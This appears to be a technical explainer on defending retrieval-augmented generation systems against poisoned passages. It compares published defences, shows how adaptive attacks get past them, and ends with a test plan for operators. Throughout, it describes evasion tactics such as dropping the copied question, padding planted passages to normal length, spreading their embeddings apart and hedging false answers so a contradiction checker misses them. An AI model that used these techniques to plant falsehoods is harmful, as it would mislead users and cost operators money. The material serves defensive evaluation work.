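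A lead of 5 to 0 withstands two planted passages, and a lead of 4 to 1 withstands one. Many systems face something closer to the last row. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) checked passages that Google Search returned for three sets of questions and found that only 19 to 31% contained the correct answer word for word. At that rate, one or two passages in five would support the correct answer.

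A vote also works well with a cap on outsiders' text, because the vote alone doesn't limit how many passages an attacker plants. If at most two of the five passages can come from tickets, and the three reviewed policies agree, the fraudster can't win the vote.

RobustRAG has the model process each passage separately, then combines the results. Counting whole answers would treat "30 days" and "one month" as different, so one version collects keywords that recur across the answers and has the model write a final answer from them. Another version averages the model's next-word predictions from each passage.

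The method comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about one question and one set of retrieved passages. It guarantees a minimum score for the answer no matter how an attacker rewrites those passages, as long as the attacker rewrites no more than a stated number of them. The guarantee therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the minimum may be low, and the answer may be wrong even without an attack.

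Having the model answer from each passage separately and then vote works worst for questions that need two passages together. Suppose one page says that the shop treats laptops as computers, and another says that customers have 14 days to return an opened computer. Neither page alone tells a customer how long she has to return an opened laptop. The model may answer "I don't know" for both pages, and then a single planted passage with a confident answer wins the vote.

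This may be what happened in tests of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one page. Jung and colleagues found that CorruptRAG, which planted only one document per question, still succeeded on 50.5 to 73.6% of these questions across three open models. On Natural Questions, where one page is usually enough, it succeeded on 28 to 55%. RobustRAG also did poorly against PoisonedRAG and CamoDocs, but those attacks planted ten documents per question, which outnumbered the genuine ones.

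### Searching for passages that agree

ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each passage alone, but it uses those answers only to decide which passages to keep. It drops any passage that doesn't answer the question. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system looks for the largest group in which no two answers conflict. The language model writes the final answer from the passages in that group together.

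Suppose passages 1, 3 and 4 give a return period of 30 days, while passages 2 and 5, which were planted, give a year. The system keeps the largest consistent group, which is 1, 3 and 4, so the planted passages never reach the final prompt. If passage 4 is missing, the two groups are the same size, and the system picks the one with passage 1 because it breaks ties by retrieval rank.

Long answers lose much less quality than they do with keywords because the model writes from whole passages. Shen and colleagues compared several methods using GPT-4o-mini and ten passages per question. In the table, the attack replaces the top passage with a false one. The news column gives the percentage of correct answers, and the biography column gives a quality score out of 100, both judged by GPT-4o.

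| Method | News, no attack | News, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 45 | 81 | 75 |
| AstuteRAG | 60 | 39 | 59 | 62 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71 | 67 | 61 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 80 | 79 |

RobustRAG's performance barely changed under attack, but its biographies were much worse even without one. Even on short questions, the accuracy it loses can cancel the protection it provides. On Natural Questions, it answered 58.0% correctly during the same attack, compared with 58.6% for ordinary RAG. ReliabilityRAG did better on both counts, though the news set has only 100 questions and the biography set only 50.

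ReliabilityRAG still has trouble with questions that need two passages, because a passage that supplies half the answer may produce "I don't know" and get dropped. None of the four datasets in the study was built to test this.

#### The guarantee behind the method

A perfect contradiction checker shows most easily why the method works. If all the genuine passages agree, they form a consistent group. Planted passages contradict genuine ones, so no consistent group can contain both. The genuine group is therefore the largest whenever fewer than half the passages are planted.

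For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove only that the chance of keeping a planted passage becomes very small as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the checker's errors are independent and rare enough. With eight genuine passages and two planted ones, a middle setting of their formula requires the checker to report a false contradiction in fewer than about 3% of pairs of genuine passages and to miss fewer than about 23% of real contradictions. The checker in the study scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores measure something slightly different from the two error rates, but they give little assurance that the checker meets both conditions.

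The proof also gives no figure for as few as ten passages, so the researchers ran simulations. They assumed a 5% rate of false contradictions and a 20 to 40% rate of missed ones. The system rarely kept a planted passage until about 3 of 10 passages, or 7 of 20, were planted. Those totals count only relevant passages, and a real search may return only three relevant passages out of ten.

Genuine passages can also disagree. When they do, the method keeps the answer that more passages support and discards the other. If the index holds three copies of an expired returns policy and one copy of the current policy, the method keeps the expired one.

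#### Trust in the ranking

For larger searches, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random pairs from 50 passages, with higher-ranked passages more likely to be drawn. The model answers from each pair, and the system looks for the largest group of answers that are consistent with one another. A planted passage ranked first has about a tenth of the total sampling weight, so about 81% of pairs should exclude it. By the paper's calculation from such figures, the method should give a sound answer at least 97.9% of the time.

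In practice, a planted passage in first place reached the final group for 61% of questions. Shen and colleagues point out that many passages didn't answer the question and dropped out, so the planted one had a much larger share of the weight.

They also designed an adaptive attack that leads the model to name both the correct answer and the false one. The contradiction checker rarely flags a conflict between "A or B" and "A". The table shows averages over five runs on the news questions with Mistral-7B.

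| Rank of the planted passage | In the final group, ordinary attack | In the final group, adaptive attack | Correct answers, ordinary attack | Correct answers, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 72.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| 25 | 12.3% | 12.6% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 71.8% | 71.2% |

When placed first, the adaptive passage passed the check more often but did no more damage. The model usually chose the correct answer when the other passages gave only that answer. The test is useful but fairly easy for the defence, because the attack weakens its false claim to pass the check. A false claim that no honest page contradicts, such as an invented product rating, could pass without being weakened.

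The planted page's rank made far more difference than the kind of attack. Shen and colleagues assume that planted pages usually rank low, because search engines have spent decades fighting spam. That is reasonable for much of the web, but a plain embedding search has no such protection, and PoisonedRAG's passages take almost all the top places. A company searching its own files would do better to weight documents by provenance instead of rank, for example by trusting approved policies more than tickets. The researchers suggest using such metadata outside web search but haven't tested it.

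The extra work was modest in the tests. With ten passages, the median time for Mistral-7B rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds on one A100 processor. Most of the added time went on answering from each passage separately, so the increase would matter more to a company that pays for every model call than to its customers.

### Checking passages against what the model knows

A model can also compare the passages with what it learned in training. If every retrieved page says that an aspirin overdose is harmless, a model that learned otherwise can reject them all, which no vote among the passages could do. This check is limited because people use retrieval mainly for facts the model didn't learn in training.

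AstuteRAG has the model write down information from its training, then compares it with the retrieved passages. TrustRAG first removes tight groups of passages with similar embeddings, because an attacker's passages for one question are often near-copies, and then makes the same comparison.

AstuteRAG and TrustRAG both seem to work well on public facts. In *SeCon-RAG*, Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested them with GPT-4o on HotpotQA. In the heaviest poisoning setting, ordinary RAG answered 12% of questions correctly, AstuteRAG 67% and TrustRAG 81%. Since planted text dominated the retrieved results, many of those correct answers probably came from what GPT-4o had learned in training.

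#### New facts look suspicious

Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional content whose answers a model can't have learned in training. The questions stand in for recent news but aren't a sample of it. The table compares NeoQA with HotpotQA, using Llama-3.1-8B and no attack.

| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without retrieval | 3.3% | 37.2% |
| Correct with ordinary RAG | 29.1% | 49.1% |
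| Correct with TrustRAG | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| Retrieved documents that TrustRAG removed | 91% | 13% |

Retrieval raised accuracy on NeoQA by 25.8 percentage points, but TrustRAG kept only 2.5 of them. On HotpotQA, where retrieval helped less, it kept about half of the gain. Several genuine reports of one event probably have similar embeddings, so they can look like an attacker's near-copies. Changing the clustering threshold didn't solve the problem, as accuracy on NeoQA stayed between 4 and 13% across settings from 0.10 to 0.99.

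Jung and colleagues have an incentive to show weaknesses in TrustRAG, which stood up well to their attack. But their result is consistent with a separate benchmark of 13 attacks, in which TrustRAG often removed every passage.

The CamoDocs attack exploits TrustRAG's main assumption by changing words in the planted documents so that their embeddings spread apart. On HotpotQA, this step raised the attack's success rate against TrustRAG from 11.5% to 28.7%. On NeoQA, TrustRAG discarded most of the useful text, yet the full attack still succeeded on 23% of questions.

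#### Removing less

SeCon-RAG tries to discard fewer good documents by removing a document only if two filters both flag it. The first looks for tight clusters of documents. In the second, a language model lists the people, things and relationships in a document and compares them with those in documents that someone has already verified.

If documents are removed only when both filters flag them, and the filters' errors are independent, two filters that each wrongly flag 10% of honest documents would remove only 1% of them, but two that each catch 90% of planted documents would remove only 81%. SeCon-RAG therefore also has the model compare each remaining passage with the question, the other passages and its own knowledge before it answers.

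In the GPT-4o test above, it answered 84% of questions correctly, slightly more than TrustRAG, and the attack succeeded on 2.4%. In a HotpotQA test with a smaller model, Mistral-12B, Si and colleagues removed the final check and reported 68% correct answers and a 56% attack success rate. These figures add up to more than 100%, so either some responses counted as both correct and false, or one of the figures is wrong.

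The method also needs ten hand-picked clean documents for each dataset, and the main results include no attack designed to evade it. All three question sets concern public facts. The method's final check relies partly on the model's knowledge, so it could reject a correct but unfamiliar policy. Requiring two filters to agree should at least preserve more text than TrustRAG does.

A company can limit this problem by using the model's knowledge only on subjects that its training covered. For example, a shop could let the model flag a passage about aspirin as doubtful but not one about the shop's return period, where the system should follow the approved policy.

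### Requiring independent sources before an agent acts

When an agent can issue refunds or place orders, a false passage can cost money before anyone reads an answer. One safeguard is to require two independent sources for any claim that an action depends on. If each source is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong at most 1% of the time. If the second source copied the first, both are still wrong 10% of the time.

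More generally, if each source is wrong with probability p and the second is a copy with probability r, the chance that both are wrong is:

$$r\,p+(1-r)\,p^2$$

If each source has a 10% chance of being wrong and half of all second sources are copied from the first, the chance that both are wrong is 5.5%. Requiring a third source doesn't help if it comes from the same press release.

This calculation applies to honest mistakes, but an attacker can easily produce as many agreeing pages as the rule requires. Different web addresses are therefore weak evidence that sources are independent. Citations are also weak evidence, because several papers can cite the same fake study, as happened with bixonimania.

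The agent's software can group pages that share an owner, long stretches of text or an original source, and count each group once. This should catch simple copying, but a language model can reword a page so thoroughly that little text matches. The software can also wrongly group independent pages, such as two honest reviews that quote the same specifications even though each reviewer tested the laptop.

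A system is safer if it requires sources that the same attacker couldn't easily control. For a purchase, the agent might check the maker's official specifications and a testing organisation chosen in advance, and ignore any rating that appears only on unfamiliar sites. This would probably exclude some good small publishers, which is reasonable when the agent is about to spend money but harder to justify when it is only collecting ideas. Software should enforce the rule, because the agents in the study of invented brands rarely sought independent evidence even after a warning.

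Some actions should require more than retrieved pages, however many there are. The shop's refund tool can take the purchase date from the order database and the return period from a setting that only two managers can change. An employee can approve refunds above a fixed amount. If a planted ticket causes the assistant to say that customers have a year to return a laptop, the customer may still read a wrong answer, but the tool won't issue a late refund.

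## How should a claimed defence be tested?

Papers that propose a defence usually report how far it lowers the attack success rate (ASR). A defence can lower ASR while causing new errors, and ASR does not measure the defence's effect on correct answers.

Suppose the shop adds planted passages to a test copy of its documents and asks 100 questions, with and without a new filter. The attack succeeds on 60 questions without the filter and on 25 with it. Matching the two answers to each question gives more detail:

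| | Attack succeeds with the filter | Attack fails with the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds without the filter | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Attack fails without the filter | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The filter stopped 45 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 10 attacks that had failed without it now succeeded. In those 10 cases, it may have discarded the returns policy, which had kept the model's answer right, and left the planted passage in place. A paper that counted only the prevented attacks would report that the filter stopped 75% of the originally successful attacks (45 of 60), although the ASR fell by just 35 points.

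Even the matched table doesn't measure usefulness. A filter that made the assistant answer "I don't know" to every question would cut the ASR to zero.

### Four answers to every question

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, propose saving four answers to each question: with and without planted passages, and with and without the defence. The question, the attacker's chosen answer and the language model stay the same. If P is the share of questions on which the defence prevents the attacker's answer and J is the share on which it introduces that answer, the net reduction is:

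$$N=P-J$$

In the shop's test, N is 0.45 − 0.10, or 0.35. The answers without planted passages give a second measure, H, which is how much more often the attacker's answer appears with the defence on than with it off.

Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and of RobustRAG's keyword method, and a prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. They used PoisonedRAG's passages, 100 questions from each of two datasets, and Llama-3-8B. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG prevented the attacker's answer on 20 questions but introduced it on 20 others, leaving the total at 60. RobustRAG prevented 15 and introduced 15, while the cautious prompt prevented 7 and introduced 19.

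These counts include any answer that contains the attacker's wording, as Zou and colleagues' scoring does. When the researchers read the 40 answers that TrustRAG changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it.

They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The table shows both measures, with one planted passage per question.

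| Defence | HotpotQA: mentions | HotpotQA: endorses | Natural Questions: mentions | Natural Questions: endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Cautious prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On Natural Questions, RobustRAG does best if an attack counts as successful whenever the response mentions the attacker's chosen answer, but TrustRAG does best if the response must endorse it. TrustRAG's long responses probably explain much of the difference, since they leave more room to discuss a false claim. Their median length was about 170 words on a separate set of ordinary questions. Even with no planted text, TrustRAG raised the number of HotpotQA responses that mentioned the attacker's chosen answer from 17 to 29.

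The judge was unsure about 9 to 13 answers in each cell. Even if every TrustRAG answer it was unsure about had endorsed the false claim, TrustRAG's totals would be 21 and 18, below RobustRAG's 34 and 20. TrustRAG's advantage on this measure therefore looks real, at least for these questions and adapted versions.

TrustRAG's effect on accuracy for ordinary questions is less clear. In a test of 200 such questions per dataset, the judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 questions from HotpotQA and 139 from Natural Questions. The earlier benchmark of 13 attacks did find a substantial loss of accuracy.

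The number of planted passages also matters. One detector looked for an unusual gap between the retrieved passages' scores. It caught 59 of 60 HotpotQA answers that contained the attacker's choice when one passage was planted, but none of 96 when five were. The five planted passages filled every retrieval slot, so there were no genuine passages for them to stand out from.

### Shortcuts in the test data

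A detector can do well in a test by recognising how researchers made the planted text. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found that a detector that did little more than look for a copy of the question caught all of these passages on Natural Questions and flagged only 2.5% of the genuine ones.

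They also examined 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used planted text that contained the question, and five used planted text with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated passages. Two used planted text with neither, and the other six were not described in enough detail to tell.

Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. In their corpus of about 24,000 documents, the retriever still returned 93% of the planted passages. Their re-implementation of RAGuard, a filter designed by Cheng and colleagues, missed 76% of the planted passages, up from 19% before the deletion.

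In the researchers' medical corpus, the planted passages were so much shorter than the genuine ones that a detector that only counted words made no mistakes. Padding the planted passages to a normal length raised the miss rate of the researchers' own detector by 98 percentage points, while deleting the question from them raised it by less than one. The pattern reversed in a financial corpus, where padding raised the miss rate by 1 point and deleting the question raised it by 42. A study that removes only one clue could therefore conclude that a detector recognises falsehood when it is relying on another clue.

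TrustRAG's original code depended much less on the copied question. Given PoisonedRAG's five passages and five honest ones for each question, it removed 99.6% of the planted passages when they included the question and 98.0% when they didn't. It looks for groups of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG supplies five similar passages per question in both cases.

A defence can remove most planted passages and still leave the user with no passages. When the researchers gave TrustRAG the five highest-scoring passages for each of 100 questions, all five were planted for 86 questions, and TrustRAG returned no passages for 84.

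These experiments are small, with 40 test questions per corpus in the main comparison. The researchers generated most of the planted text from templates and re-implemented most of the defences themselves. The test on PoisonedRAG's own passages avoids these templates and is the best evidence that the copied question inflated some published results.

### From a ranking to a fixed cut-off

Many detectors give each passage a suspicion score, and researchers often summarise how well the scores work with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than random.

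An operator needs a cut-off score as well as a ranking. Suppose honest passages score between 0.05 and 0.10 and planted ones score about 0.90, so the operator blocks anything above 0.50. An attacker then changes the style of the planted passages, and their scores fall to 0.30. They still outscore every honest passage, so the AUROC remains 1, but the filter now blocks none of them.

When Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted medical passages with shuffled words, their detector still had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the planted passages at its fixed cut-off. Resetting the cut-off to flag 5% of honest passages would have reduced the misses to 32.1%. After they removed both the copied question and the length difference, the AUROC fell to 0.503, which is close to chance, so changing the cut-off could not help.

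If a score is a reliable probability, the operator can derive the cut-off from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a passage is planted. Passing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed attack, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of losing an honest passage. If a missed attack costs ρ times as much, blocking is the better choice when:

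$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

With ρ equal to 10, the shop should block any passage with at least a 9% chance of being planted. But a detector trained on data in which a third of the passages are planted will probably give misleading probabilities in a corpus where almost none are. The copied question can also push nearly every score close to 0 or 1, where any reasonable cut-off gives the same decisions, so a test may not reveal that the cut-off was badly chosen.

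### An attacker who knows the design

A defence should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows how the defence works. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tailored attacks to ten proposed methods for detecting inputs meant to fool machine-learning classifiers, and defeated all ten. Later researchers got similar results against other defences.

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested their own three-layer defence in *TriShieldRAG*. The first layer screens each document for suspicious text. The second scores the remaining documents for trust, and the third asks three language models from different companies to answer from the same documents. If no two models agree, the system drops the least trusted third of the documents and tries once more.

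The researchers first ran PoisonedRAG's released attack, with five planted passages per question. They then changed only the formatting, leaving out the copied question and giving each document an ordinary title. They didn't rewrite the false passages or use the retriever to tune them. The table gives average attack success rates on 100 questions per dataset.

| Dataset | Defence | Known attack | Adaptive attack |
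|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

The first layer had produced nearly all the protection. It blocked documents with a suspicion score of 0.5 or more, and a copied question scored exactly 0.5. Without the question, all 500 planted documents for each dataset passed.

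Leaving out the question lowered the attack's success against the undefended system from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions, contrary to Mohanty and colleagues' claim that doing so has no downside for the attacker. Against the defended system, the change still helped the attacker a great deal.

The finding that the defence gave no measurable protection held on both datasets. The evidence that it made matters worse is weaker, because the six-point increase appeared only on Natural Questions and the repeated trials used the same 100 questions.

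#### Why the later layers failed together

The second layer combines a document's source s, its consistency with the other retrieved documents c, and its relevance r:

$$\text{trust}=0.45\,s+0.35\,c+0.20\,r$$

Consistency here means shared words. Documents written to support the same false claim share many words, so they can look more consistent than genuine documents about different aspects of the subject. Mohanty and colleagues expected this to happen only when more than half the retrieved documents were planted. They measured the threshold at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO.

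The test labelled planted documents as poisoned, which is information a real system would lack. This helped the layer by giving those documents a source value of 0.1 instead of the 0.5 given to documents of unknown origin.

The three models in the last layer read the same retrieved documents, so they can all make the same mistake. In a separate test on Natural Questions, the researchers controlled how many of the five documents were planted:

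| Planted documents among the five | Attack success | Average agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when every document was false. Their agreement measured how consistent the documents were, and using models from three companies didn't make the evidence independent. RobustRAG addresses this problem more directly by answering from each passage separately, although it still needs enough uncorrupted passages.

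The paper also blames the retry step for discarding honest documents during an attack, but its figures fit that explanation poorly. The retry discarded an honest document on 11 of 100 questions when nothing was planted, but on none when three or more of the five documents were planted. The vote may have done more harm, since on several questions the two smaller models outvoted Claude when it had answered correctly or warned of a contradiction.

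### How common is adaptive testing?

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems. Only 48 of them left trained annotators with little concern about the adaptive testing. Only 11 tested an attacker who could send several queries and adjust them based on the responses. Yet 108 of the 118 reported that their defence improved protection.

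The figures for the whole survey understate how often poisoning defences face adaptive attacks, because many of the papers concern privacy or copyright. Among the 47 papers on poisoning, prompt injection and tracing answers to sources, the annotators had little concern about adaptive testing in 51%, and the rest had weaker evidence. Across the whole survey, 61% of papers raised high concern because they didn't properly report statistical uncertainty.

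Their results are also hard to compare. The papers used 278 datasets, and 61 papers reported an ASR or a similar measure. Depending on the paper, an attack counted as successful if the system gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer, followed the attacker's instruction or leaked personal data, so readers can't rank an ASR of 5% in one paper against 10% in another without checking what each paper counted.

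### A test plan for an operator

A company can run the following tests on a copy of its system. The tests should use the company's own documents and questions, and the model should be unlikely to know the answers from training.

| Test | What to run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Ordinary questions with nothing planted | Correct, wrong and declined answers, with and without the defence |
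| Poisoned accuracy | The same questions with one, three and five planted passages | Correct answers, endorsements of the false claim, and attacks prevented and introduced |
| False removals | Honest passages, including the only copy of a policy | The share removed at the cut-off in use, and questions left with no passages |
| Adaptive attack | Planted passages revised by someone who knows the defence | Whether they still reach the top-k, make the false claim and change the answer |
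| Recent facts | Rules that changed after the model's training | How often the defence removes the new rule or the answer reverts to the old one |
| Cost and delay | A realistic mix of questions | Extra model calls, typical response times and the slowest responses |

The company should save the complete answers and passages so that someone can check the scoring. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of RobustRAG's final answers. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, this error made the attack appear to succeed 23 times out of 100, instead of the 60 found by scoring the full answers.

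When comparing answers with and without the defence, only the questions whose outcome changed show a difference between them. If the defence had no overall effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. With b attacks prevented and c introduced, where c is the smaller number, the chance of a split at least this uneven is:

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

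If the defence had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 8 prevented and 2 introduced would still occur about 11% of the time, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck. For the 45 and 10 in the shop's example, the probability is about 2 in a million. Even if no attack succeeds on 100 questions, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

The adaptive test can start with easy changes to the planted passages, such as removing copied questions, matching the length of honest documents and varying the wording from one passage to the next. The tester should run retrieval again after each change. If a revised passage gets past the filter but no longer reaches the top-k, the attack has failed at retrieval rather than at the filter. A defence that passes these tests may still fail against a more determined attacker.

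A defence needs a separate test on recent facts because a real correction can look like an attack, as either may include a statement that an earlier answer is outdated. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that they didn't test whether detectors could distinguish the two. The shop could collect 50 genuine notices of policy changes and write 50 false ones in the same style. A filter that removes 90% of the false notices and 85% of the genuine ones mostly recognises notices, whether true or false. The shop should also test the whole system on the genuine changes, since TrustRAG discarded most of the useful documents when the facts were new to the model.

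The delay a defence adds depends heavily on the hardware. On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured an average of 0.13 seconds per question for TrustRAG's first stage and 0.49 for RAGuard. Their version of ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check took 7.3 seconds, far longer than the whole system took in Shen and colleagues' tests on a graphics processor.

The number of model calls matters too. TriShieldRAG makes three calls per question, and up to six when the models disagree, compared with one for ordinary RAG. At 10,000 questions a day, that is 30,000 to 60,000 calls. The average response time can understate the delay for customers whose questions trigger the second round, so the shop should time those questions separately.
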